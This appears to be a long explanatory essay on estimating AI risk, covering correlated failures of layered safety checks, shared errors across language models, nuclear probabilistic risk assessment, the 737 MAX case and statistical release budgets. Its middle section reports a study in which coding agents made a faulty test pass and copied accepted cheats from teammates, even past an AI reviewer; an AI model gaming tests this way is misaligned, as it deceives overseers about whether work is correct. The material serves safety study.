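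Reactor safety engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes, the *beta-factor model*. It splits each component's failure probability Q into a shared part, βQ, and an independent part, (1 − β)Q. Both components fail if the shared cause occurs or if both fail independently, so

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The two checks together therefore miss about 1 in 10,000 dangerous answers, about 100 times as many as they would if they failed independently.

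| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Dangerous answers that pass both checks | Severe failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 0.365 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 4 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 37 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 365 |

A third check with the same blind spot would barely help, because the first term would stay at 0.0001. The developer would gain more by finding the shared cause. Even a β of 0.1% doubles the number of severe failures, and few developers could show that their β is that low.

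Nuclear plants have measured how often machines fail together from a shared cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1.07% for the share of motor-driven pump failure events that disable two pumps at once. For a pair of pumps, β is then about 2%, because each such event counts as two failures. Two checks with that β would still miss 22 times as many dangerous answers as two independent checks.

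To estimate β for its own checks, a developer can run the second check on the cases that the first missed. With 100,000 dangerous test answers, the first check would miss about 100. If the second missed ten of those, β would be roughly 10%, with a 95% range of about 5% to 18%. This takes far fewer cases than waiting for joint misses that occur once in a million cases, but the test answers have to include the kinds that both checks miss.

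The dependence that makes two checks more likely to miss together also slightly lowers the chance that at least one of them misses, from 0.200% to 0.190% in the example. Li (2026) proves a general version in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. Overlapping failures reduce the risk when any single failure does harm, because fewer occasions have a failure, and increase it when harm requires all the safeguards to fail. The union bound therefore holds even when failures share a cause, but multiplying the safeguards' miss rates is safe only when they don't.

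Li also measured dependence between two stages of a system for detecting network attacks, using six open language models. One stage classified the traffic and the other identified the variant of attack. The correlation between their errors ranged from about 0 to 0.78, depending on the task, and averaged 0.30. Li compared stages run by the same model with stages run by different models, and traced the correlation to inputs that were hard for both stages rather than to anything inside a shared model. If that holds more widely, a developer that buys its second check from another company may find that both checks still fail on many of the same inputs.

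### Thirty-four models with the same wrong answers

A clinical study offers the clearest evidence that different models can fail on the same cases. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models from seven families, ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. They repeated the test under six conditions, including no extra information, retrieved articles, and a clinician's summary of the relevant evidence. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options were *high-risk errors*, those that could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on them.

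With no extra information, the 34 models made high-risk errors on 12.0% of the questions on average. Each of the 15 worst questions produced high-risk errors in 18 to 33 models (53% to 97%), and on two of these questions all 34 models were wrong. If high-risk errors were spread at random across the questions, about four models would make one on a typical question, and the chance of 18 or more doing so on a given question would be below 1 in 100 million.

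Voting did not remove the shared errors. Wind and colleagues formed four teams of three models and took each team's majority answer. On average, all three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions without extra information and 6.5% with retrieved articles. Three independent models with the panel's average error rate of 26.5% would all be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and would choose the same wrong option less often still. Combining models from different companies did not reliably help. Without extra information, a team of large models from three companies agreed on a wrong answer on 7.0% of questions, compared with 7.5% for three sizes of one company's model. With retrieved articles, the mixed team did worse, at 9.0% against 5.5%.

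Asking one model repeatedly also helped little. In eight models that mostly answered each question 20 times, taking the most common answer lowered high-risk errors only from 9.4% to 9.1%. The clinician's summary, by contrast, lowered them from 12.0% to 2.6% across all 34 models. That reduction is an upper limit on what better information could achieve, because the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the summaries. Still, it suggests that the models failed for a common reason, a lack of the relevant facts, and that supplying those facts helped them all.

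Larger studies find similar overlap outside medicine. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even from different companies, so as models improve, their remaining errors could become more alike. The agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. Shared errors matter when one model judges another, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

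*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even stronger link among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whose errors on 568 yes-or-no forecasts had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures are harder to interpret because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and every model faces the same outcome. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

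### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that can see each other's work may also copy each other's failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents that tested how cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would always fail. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

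When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the cheating had a common cause in the strict sense. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated, and Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it. A developer that puts such a sentence in every copy's instructions changes the failure rate of all the copies at once.

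The rest was contagion, in which one failure causes others. To track it, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. Warnings from the honest agents held the share to 12%.

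Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. A warning worked much better before the record contained an accepted cheat than afterwards, when 82% of agents still cheated.

Contagion is a bigger problem for a ledger than the bursts in the earlier example because it raises the average number of failures, which the bursts left unchanged. A developer that tested 1,000 agents one at a time would expect about 70 cheats, but it should expect about 940 if all the agents saw an accepted cheat.

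The size of an outbreak depends on how many further failures each failure triggers. If that number averages m, and m is below 1, one initial failure leads on average to 1/(1 − m) failures in total. That is two at m = 0.5, ten at m = 0.9 and 1,000 at m = 0.999. Once m exceeds 1, an outbreak can keep growing until no agents are left for it to reach.

Vaid's rates come from a narrow setting. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In a separate experiment, however, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated more on a new problem in the same conversation, 70% against 32%.

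### Modelling dependence

The simplest approach is to group things that are likely to fail together into *correlation classes*. In Mohammadi's design, an operator can declare a class for a set of tasks, or the software can infer a shared trigger when many agents propose similar actions at once. Each further action in the class then uses more of the budget than it would alone. The operator needs to know what the agents share, which is easy to record, and how much more of the budget each action should use, which Mohammadi leaves as an open problem.

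Reactor engineers group components in a similar way. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes groups of components that are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Engineers then use past events to estimate how often a failure disables two members of a group, three members, and so on. The NRC warns that modelling uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failures. New data are also becoming scarce as plants become more reliable. Ma and colleagues report that recorded common-cause events in American plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. An AI developer could learn a good deal from clusters of moderate failures, but it would start with no record of severe ones.

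*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a single number, ρ, to describe shared errors in a group of AI agents, much as the beta-factor model does for shared failures. With probability ρ, all the agents are right or wrong together, and otherwise they are independent. Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time and ρ is 0.1. Adding agents makes independent errors less and less likely to produce a wrong majority, but shared errors will still make the vote wrong at least 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), however many agents vote.

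One number for how failures overlap, or even one for each pair of steps, may not be enough, because Li proved that pairwise information can't determine the total risk of three or more steps. For example, suppose three checks each miss 20 of 1,000 dangerous answers, and every pair of checks shares ten misses. Ten dangerous answers get past all three checks if every pair shares the same ten, but none do if each pair shares a separate ten.

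A *copula* describes the dependence separately from the individual risks. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies this tool from finance to AI. By a result called Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution F can be written as

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)),

where F₁ to Fₙ are the separate distributions and C is the copula. The developer can fit each distribution to its own data and then choose a C that links them.

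That choice matters most for extreme events, where data is scarcest. Suppose each of two checks misses an answer when its score falls in the worst 0.1%, and the correlation parameter is 0.5. Under a Gaussian copula, which is based on the bell curve, both checks miss the same answer about once in 18,000 answers. Under a t copula with four degrees of freedom, which makes joint extremes more common, this happens roughly once in 4,000. If each check missed 1 answer in a million, the second would miss about a quarter of the answers the first missed under the t copula, but less than 1% of them under the Gaussian. Ordinary test results could fit both models about equally well.

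Perrier acknowledges that AI failure data are scarce and suggests starting with "lookalike" distributions from comparable processes, such as conventional warehouse robots, and updating them as data come in. This could give a reasonable first guess for a single component. It is less convincing for estimating how failures in copies of a model depend on each other, because conventional robots don't share weights or learn to cheat from each other's records.

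The most cautious option is to assume the worst possible dependence between failures, which requires knowing only the individual risks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* does this for a fleet by assuming that all agents have their worst outcomes at the same time and adding up their losses.

| Assumption about the two checks | Data needed beyond each miss rate | Answers that pass both |
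|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evidence of no shared causes | 1 in 1 million |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | Paired scores, including extreme ones | 1 in 18,000 |
| Beta factor of 10% | Second check's results on the first's misses | 1 in 9,900 |
| t copula, correlation 0.5 | Paired scores, including extreme ones | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Worst case | None | 1 in 1,000 |

In the worst case, the second check adds nothing. Assuming this is probably too pessimistic for most pairs of checks, but it is a sensible starting point, and the developer can give the second check credit once tests show that it catches what the first one misses.

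The chance of at least one failure is highest when failures never overlap, and the union bound already covers that case. A developer therefore has little to gain from a more refined model of it. Li used data on both stages of the attack-detection system to try to tighten the bound on total error. The resulting bound was 13.7% lower than the union bound with a large enough sample, but higher with a small one.

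## How nuclear power and aviation track accumulated risk

Severe nuclear accidents, like severe AI failures, are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency directly. A regulator may want to know whether a reactor's core will melt once in 10,000 years or once in 100,000, but no reactor has run for 100 years. Since the 1970s, engineers have therefore calculated the frequency from smaller, more common events, such as pumps failing to start or storms cutting a plant off from the grid. This calculation is the core of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

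### From a first fault to a yearly frequency

A PRA starts with *initiating events*, which disturb normal operation and require a response, such as a burst pipe, a fire or a loss of outside power. Analysts estimate how often each one happens in a year. An *event tree* then sets out what could follow. At each branch a safeguard either works or fails, so each path through the tree is one possible sequence of events. If a safeguard has many parts, analysts also draw a *fault tree*, which works backwards from the safeguard's failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Analysts multiply the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along each path, then add the results for paths that end in the same kind of harm.

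For a reactor, the main result is the *core damage frequency*, the estimated number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Estimating how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm takes further analysis and more assumptions. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, therefore uses core damage frequency as a stand-in for the public's risk of fatal cancer. For the risk of early death, it uses the frequency of large releases that happen before evacuation or other emergency measures take effect.

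The same method works for the invented assistant, with more invented numbers. Suppose the initiating event is a request for help from someone who intends to attack a crowd, and one interaction in 10 million is such a request, or 3,650 a year. The model refuses 90% of these requests, and a filter blocks 99% of the dangerous answers it does give. When an answer gets past the filter, a review team notices and has the attacker stopped in time in 90% of cases.

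| What happens | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 3,650 × 0.9 | 3,285 |
| The model answers, but the filter blocks it | 3,650 × 0.1 × 0.99 | 361 |
| The answer gets through, but the review team stops the attacker | 3,650 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 3.3 |
| The attack goes ahead | 3,650 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.365 |

The last line is the assistant's severe failure rate. A full PRA would include a tree like this for every initiating event and add up the results.

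A fault tree can break down the filter's 1% by cause. Suppose the filter lets a dangerous answer through if it is offline, which has a probability of 0.2%, or if both of its classifiers miss the answer. The first classifier misses 10% of dangerous answers, and the second misses 8% of the ones the first missed, so both miss 0.8%. The two routes add up to 1%. The tree also shows that keeping the filter online at all times would cut the attacks by a fifth, to 0.292 a year.

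The developer could check most of these numbers without waiting for an attack. If it can recognise the requests, it would see about ten a day and one dangerous answer a day. It could test the filter on dangerous answers it produces itself. The review team's failure rate is the weakest number because fewer than four answers a year reach the team, so measuring the rate from real cases would take decades.

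Errors in the inputs also multiply. Suppose each of the four numbers (the frequency and the three failure probabilities) could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result could be wrong by a factor of about nine, giving a range from one attack in 25 years to three a year. If a single misjudgement causes all four errors, such as a wrong idea of who the attackers are, the factor is 81. The NRC asks analysts to account for such links when they matter, and to compare the mean of the whole range with the agency's limits. The mean is higher than the best guess when the range extends further above that guess than below it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is 0.68 attacks a year, almost twice the best guess of 0.365.

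These are all *parameter uncertainties*, or errors in the numbers. The NRC distinguishes them from *model uncertainty*, where analysts may have misunderstood how something works, and *completeness uncertainty*, where they have left something out. Analysts can put a range on a parameter and try alternative models, but estimating the size of an omission is difficult or impossible. The tree above, for example, has no path for an attacker who collects a procedure one harmless-looking step at a time.

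### Limits on each change to a plant

Nuclear plants change throughout their lives. An owner may want to test a valve less often, for example, which may add a little risk. Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes how the NRC judges such requests. Its latest version is from 2018, following versions from 1998, 2002 and 2011, according to the NRC's list *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, last updated in February 2026.

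| Calculated change in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Decrease | Meets the guideline |
| Increase below 1 in 1 million | Considers it without a calculated total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Increase between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
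| Increase above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times stricter, and a change has to meet both sets. The NRC stresses that all the figures are approximate. It reviews a request more intensively as the request approaches a boundary. An owner can argue that its own analysis overstated the risk or left out a benefit.

These limits on single changes do not by themselves keep the total increase in risk small. A plant with a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 could make 80 changes that each add 1 in a million before it reached 1 in 10,000. The NRC therefore wants the decision process to track the cumulative effect of changes, including any that reduce risk. Ideally, the plant's PRA already reflects all earlier changes. The owner has to submit a list of any it does not reflect, with the calculated risk of each, the equipment affected,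 any arguments based on judgement instead of numbers, any precautions the owner promised, and the results of monitoring.

Rerunning the whole model can also reveal interactions that adding up the risk from each change would miss. Suppose one change lets the owner test a backup pump less often, and another makes the plant rely on that pump more. Each adds little risk alone, but together they may add much more than the sum of the two increases. A PRA that includes both changes will show this if it models the pump properly.

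A plant owner can also reduce accumulated risk, which a data holder can't do with privacy loss. The NRC allows owners to combine changes that raise risk with others that lower it, but they shouldn't accept more risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in exchange for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. A limit based only on total risk would allow that trade whenever the total fell. The restriction seems sensible because an estimated reduction in risk from rare earthquakes may not be real.

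The NRC now proposes to let owners approve more changes themselves. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers, sets out the conditions. Each change must add less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year to the core damage frequency, and the cumulative frequency must stay below 1 in 10,000. The plant in the example could approve nearly 160 such changes before it reached that limit. Owners would also have to maintain adequate safety margins and defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one). The committee supports the proposal but says the draft guidance does little to explain how owners should judge these last two conditions, a judgement that NRC staff currently check. It wants the staff to concentrate on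 that judgement in their first audits of owner-approved changes. In August 2026, slides for the NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a public meeting about the proposal, gave December as the estimated date for the final rule.

### A deadline that moves with the risk

A reactor's *technical specifications*, which are part of its licence, list the equipment it needs for safe operation. Traditionally, each item has a fixed repair deadline. *Draft Revised Model Safety Evaluation for Traveler TSTF-505* (Cusumano, 2018) gives the example of a plant that has seven days to restore an out-of-service subsystem. If it misses the deadline, it must enter a first stage of shutdown within six hours and a deeper one within 36. The seven-day deadline is the same even if several other things in the plant are broken.

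Under *risk-managed technical specifications*, a plant can calculate a longer deadline from its current risk. Pietrangelo (2006), of the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, sent the NRC a draft of the method. Its main additions to the existing maintenance rules were the calculated deadline and a running total of the risk that plants take on by using it. According to the draft, more flexible deadlines would avoid unnecessary changes in a plant's operating state.

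The final guidance, NEI 06-09, gives each outage a budget of 1 in 100,000 for the added probability of core damage. The allowed time in years is

0.00001 / (core damage frequency with the equipment out − normal core damage frequency).

Suppose the normal frequency is 2 in 100,000 a year, and losing a pump raises it to 20 in 100,000. The difference is 18 in 100,000, so the budget lasts 20 days. The operator must have extra precautions in place by the time the outage has used a tenth of the budget, which takes two days. Now suppose a second pump breaks after eight days, when the outage has used 39% of its budget, and raises the frequency to 60 in 100,000. The remaining 61% will last less than four more days, so the deadline moves from day 20 to day 12.

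For planned work, the operator has to calculate the new deadline before changing anything. After an unexpected breakdown, it has 12 hours to do this, or until the ordinary repair deadline if that comes first. Cusumano adds that while the cause of a breakdown is unclear, the operator has to allow for the possibility that similar equipment has the same fault. The new deadline can't exceed 30 days, however low the calculated risk.

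NEI 06-09 also bars operators from deliberately entering a state in which the core damage frequency is above 1 in 1,000 a year. Without that rule, the budget would allow a plant to run for almost nine hours at 1 in 100 a year.

The calculated deadline works much like a privacy filter, but each outage gets a new budget, so someone also has to add up the risk across outages. NEI 06-09 requires the operator to do this at least every 24 months, counting the time spent beyond the ordinary deadlines, and to compare the average yearly increase in risk with the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174. In the first version of the example, a full 20-day outage adds 6.5 in a million to the risk after its first seven days. One such outage a year stays within the limit of 10 in a million, but two exceed it. This tally is more like a privacy odometer, since exceeding the limit doesn't shut the plant down, though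 the operator has to find the cause and correct it.

The developer of the invented assistant could use the same calculation when a safeguard goes offline. Without the filter, the event tree gives 36.5 attacks a year instead of 0.365. If the developer allowed each filter outage to add at most 0.01 expected attacks, the assistant could run without the filter for about 2.4 hours.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

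The nuclear limits apply to one reactor at a time. If a country had 100 reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of an accident at any of them would be 1% a year, or about a third over 40 years. Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets no limit on that total. Aviation regulators calculate the risk to a whole fleet, because a design flaw affects every aircraft of the same type.

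On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then ran its standard calculation for a flaw in an airliner, which estimates how many fatal accidents the flaw will cause. It multiplies the number of aircraft affected by their remaining flying time, the rate at which the fault occurs, and the probability that the fault leads to a fatal accident.

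The analysis estimated that if nobody fixed the software, there would be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which was expected to grow to about 4,800 aircraft flying for up to 45 years. That is roughly one crash every three years. The FAA had already ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for countering the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated on another 737 MAX, which crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the analysis public in December 2019.

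Fifteen crashes is an alarming total, but the risk during the few months needed for the repair looked small. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 45 years amount to one per 14,400 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft were in service during the 132 days between the two crashes, or about 127 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of a second crash in that time was just under 1%.

The estimate was probably much too low, although the second crash doesn't prove it, since events with a 1% chance do happen. An estimate based only on the record, of one crash in fewer than 200 aircraft-years, would have put the chance of another before March at around 50%. That method is too pessimistic because people tend to use it only after a crash, but it came closer here. The weakest input to the model was probably the pilots' response. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that they would recognise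 the fault and correct it within seconds, but the crew in Ethiopia carried out some of the steps in the FAA's instructions and still lost control.

The case shows why an AI developer's ledger needs both a long-run total and a figure for the period until a fix is ready. It also shows that the first severe failure is evidence about the risk model behind the ledger. If that model had rated the failure very unlikely, the developer should also distrust its forecast of the next one.

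### How well PRA has predicted accidents

The first large reactor PRA, the *Reactor Safety Study* that the NRC published in 1975, estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The world's commercial reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had three major core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. One accident in about 6,700 reactor-years is three times the estimated frequency. Three cores melted at Fukushima, so counting cores instead of accidents makes it five times the estimate. A looser definition of a core-melt accident would add several smaller ones.

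With only three accidents, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 2,300, a range that includes the 1975 estimate. The study also looked only at American reactors, which differ greatly from the one at Chernobyl. American plants have had one major core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and if the 1975 estimate is right, the chance of at least one in that time was 22%. After half a century of experience, we still can't tell whether the estimate was right to within a factor of several.

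The way the accidents happened is more informative about PRA's weaknesses. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and turned down a working safeguard. The 1975 study had recognised small leaks as an important danger but largely left out the possibility that operators would do this. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment of several reactors at once, but Japanese risk studies had concentrated on faults inside the plant. More accurate failure rates for pumps and valves would not have helped much in either case, because analysts had left out or barely examined the sequences of events that led to the accidents.

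Analysts have since added many such paths, but they still cannot model some. The NRC acknowledges that a PRA cannot explicitly assess how the quality of an organisation affects its plant's risk. A well-run plant and a badly run one may therefore have similar PRAs until their equipment records differ.

Analysts also leave some events out deliberately. Draft guidance that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed in 2026 would not require safety assessments to cover initiating events rarer than 1 in a million per reactor-year, unless another regulation did. Each event may be safe to ignore, but 100 different events just below that threshold would together happen almost once in 10,000 years at a given reactor. Most of them would damage the core only if other safeguards also failed, so the added risk is probably far smaller than that. But an analyst who screens events one at a time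 won't learn how large the combined risk is. An AI developer who ignored every failure below some tiny probability would have the same problem on a larger scale.

### Estimates, rates and layers

A differential privacy guarantee sets an upper limit on privacy loss, while a PRA estimates the frequency of the accident sequences its analysts thought of. A developer that kept its PRA estimates within a budget of 1% would have good reason to think the risk was about 1%, but no guarantee that it wasn't higher.

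A PRA makes up for this by showing where the risk comes from. The event tree shows that losing the filter multiplies the risk of an attack by 100, whereas an epsilon of 0.1 doesn't show what to fix. The tree can also count all three safeguards. Under the worst-case assumption about shared failures, only the most reliable one, the filter, would count, and the limit would be 36.5 attacks a year, 100 times the tree's estimate.

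The two methods also treat the past differently. Core damage frequency is a rate, so running for 20 years without an accident doesn't use any of it up, and the risk from a change lasts only as long as the change does. A rate suits one-off failures but not leaks of personal facts, because the danger from those leaks builds up.

The NRC requires owners to show defence in depth as well as a low total. It describes four layers: a design that withstands hazards, systems that prevent core damage, a containment that holds radioactive material in, and protection of the public through the plant's location and evacuation plans. If a change badly weakened the containment, the NRC could object even if the calculated core damage frequency stayed the same. The layers are meant partly for failures that no PRA includes. An evacuation plan, for example, can save lives whatever caused the accident.

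The NRC prefers safety functions built into the plant to procedures that staff carry out, and plant owners must justify relying on procedures instead. By that standard, the review team in the event tree is a weaker layer than the filter, regardless of their failure rates. When an analysis is uncertain and a change could affect much of the plant, the NRC expects the owner to introduce the change in phases and watch for deterioration, including faults that could spread to similar equipment.

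These precautions matter more for a new technology, because fewer of its possible failures are known. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards makes this argument about advanced reactors. Existing requirements grew out of experience with large water-cooled plants, so meeting them may not provide enough defence in depth for a reactor with a new coolant and little operating history. AI systems differ even more from the plants that PRA was designed for, because users, unlike pumps, change their behaviour to get around safeguards. An AI developer should therefore rely less on a low calculated risk total than a reactor owner would, and more on safeguards that work even when the calculation is wrong, such as the ability to withdraw a model quickly.

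### A version of PRA for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) turns the method into a procedure for assessing general-purpose AI systems. Assessors first work through a taxonomy of the system's features, such as its capabilities, knowledge of particular subjects, tools and access. This is meant to reveal hazards that a list of well-known disasters would miss. For the invented assistant, they might ask what harm could come from its knowledge of medicines.

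They then trace the pathways from each feature to harm in society, working forwards from the feature and backwards from the harm, much as reactor analysts combine event trees and fault trees. They assign each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band. If a scenario is too unfamiliar to judge directly, they split it into parts that are easier to estimate and compare those parts with reference scales. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice so that others can challenge it. A workbook combines the entries into a report card with overall risk estimates.

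The record of assumptions is probably the most useful part, because it forces a developer to explain why it thinks a risk is small. The overall estimates are harder to trust. Suppose the assessors find 50 pathways to a severe failure and give each a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. The total is then between 0.5% and 5% a year, so a developer couldn't tell whether it had met a limit of 1%. The range would be wider if the assessors had put some pathways in the wrong band, and the total leaves out any pathway they missed.

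The paper presents a method and a tool, but doesn't compare its estimates with harms that later occurred. Reactor analysts have few accidents against which to check their final figure, but they do have decades of records for pumps, valves and generators. For AI, many of the inputs are expert judgements. A developer could start to test these judgements on moderate failures, which happen every day. It could ask assessors who had not seen the assistant's logs to estimate how many moderate failures occur each day, then compare their answers with the true figure of about 100. If they said 5 or 5,000, their estimates for severe failures would deserve little trust. An accurate answer would be only weak evidence that those estimates are reliable, because severe failures may happen in quite different ways.

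## Carrying the account from one model version to the next

A reactor owner who changes how often staff test a valve can update the plant's PRA for that one change. But the developer of the invented assistant replaces the whole model every 60 days, and any number in its old risk estimate may be wrong for the new version. The developer therefore needs to track, alongside the ledger of failures in use, the cumulative probability that it has ever approved a version no better than its predecessor. A *release error budget* is a limit on that probability, divided among successive approval decisions.

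The two totals can change independently. If a wrongly approved version fails 1.01 times in a million interactions instead of once, it adds 60 moderate failures to the usual 6,000 over its 60 days. If it fails twice in a million, it adds 6,000. In both cases, the release total rises by one wrong approval. A developer could also get every approval right and still have tens of thousands of moderate failures a year.

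Suppose the developer tests each new version against the current one, and a version that is no better has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tests six versions in a year, none is better, and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. For 60 such versions over ten years, the probability is 95%. This is the worst case, because a test can't wrongly approve a version that is better, but the developer doesn't know in advance which versions are.

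### One error budget for all future releases

*Statistical Gödel Machines*, the method by Wu and colleagues for controlling such errors, is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such a proof is usually unavailable for a neural network, so the statistical version accepts test results instead. Before test k, the developer freezes the current and candidate versions, fixes the scoring rule, and reserves an error allowance αₖ. The developer then draws new examples and scores both versions on each one. The candidate replaces the current version if it passes.

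The theorem requires that whenever candidate k is no better than the current version, its probability of passing, given everything that happened before the test, is at most αₖ. The allowances αₖ must also never add up to more than a preset total δ. The probability of ever approving a version that is no better than the one it replaces is then at most δ.

Let Bₖ be the event that candidate k is no better and passes anyway. By the union bound,

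P(B₁ or B₂ or …) ≤ Σ P(Bₖ) ≤ E[Σ αₖ] ≤ δ,

as in the earlier proof for adaptive failure probabilities.

A developer that doesn't know how many releases lie ahead can set the allowance for the kth release at αₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first k allowances add up to 0.05 × k/(k + 1), which approaches 5% but never reaches it.

Smaller allowances require more evidence. If the candidate's true gain is μ on a score between 0 and 1, and the developer accepts a probability β of missing that gain, it is enough to have

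n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

comparisons, each of which scores both versions on the same example. The table assumes a gain of 0.01, such as one more correct answer in 100, and a 90% chance of detecting it.

| Test number | Error allowance | Total allowance so far | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 236,000 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.3% | 275,000 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% | 298,000 |
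| 6 | 0.12% | 4.3% | 338,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.5% | 368,000 |
| 60 | 0.0014% | 4.9% | 473,000 |

The number of comparisons depends on the logarithm of the allowance, so the 60th test needs only twice as many as the first, even though its allowance is about 1,800 times smaller. The size of the gain matters far more, since halving it to 0.005 quadruples every number in the last column. Failed tests count towards k, so a developer that tries five candidates for every release will reach the 60th test in two years instead of ten.

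A gain in the average score is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a new version halves the moderate failure rate, from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. The formula above requires about 95 trillion comparisons, because it allows for every possible pattern of scores. Wu and colleagues also use a more sensitive test, based only on the examples on which exactly one version fails. If the two versions fail independently, that test needs about 60 million comparisons, which is feasible if the judge makes no mistakes. For the same improvement in severe failures, it would need about 6 trillion, or 164 years of the assistant's traffic. The release budget can therefore cover average quality and perhaps moderate failures, but not severe ones. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

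### What the budget bought in experiments

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that calculates integrals and adjusts how finely it divides them. They ran 2,000 trials of 40 rounds each. A quick check on eight problems approved at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of trials. With the error budget, no trial had a wrong approval, and the program solved 77.7% of problems at the end, compared with 75.8% under the quick check. The error budget took nearly nine times as many comparisons. Testing every change at a flat 5%, with no lifetime budget, also produced no wrong approvals and used slightly fewer comparisons than the error budget. When the problems required more precision, even the quick check made no errors.

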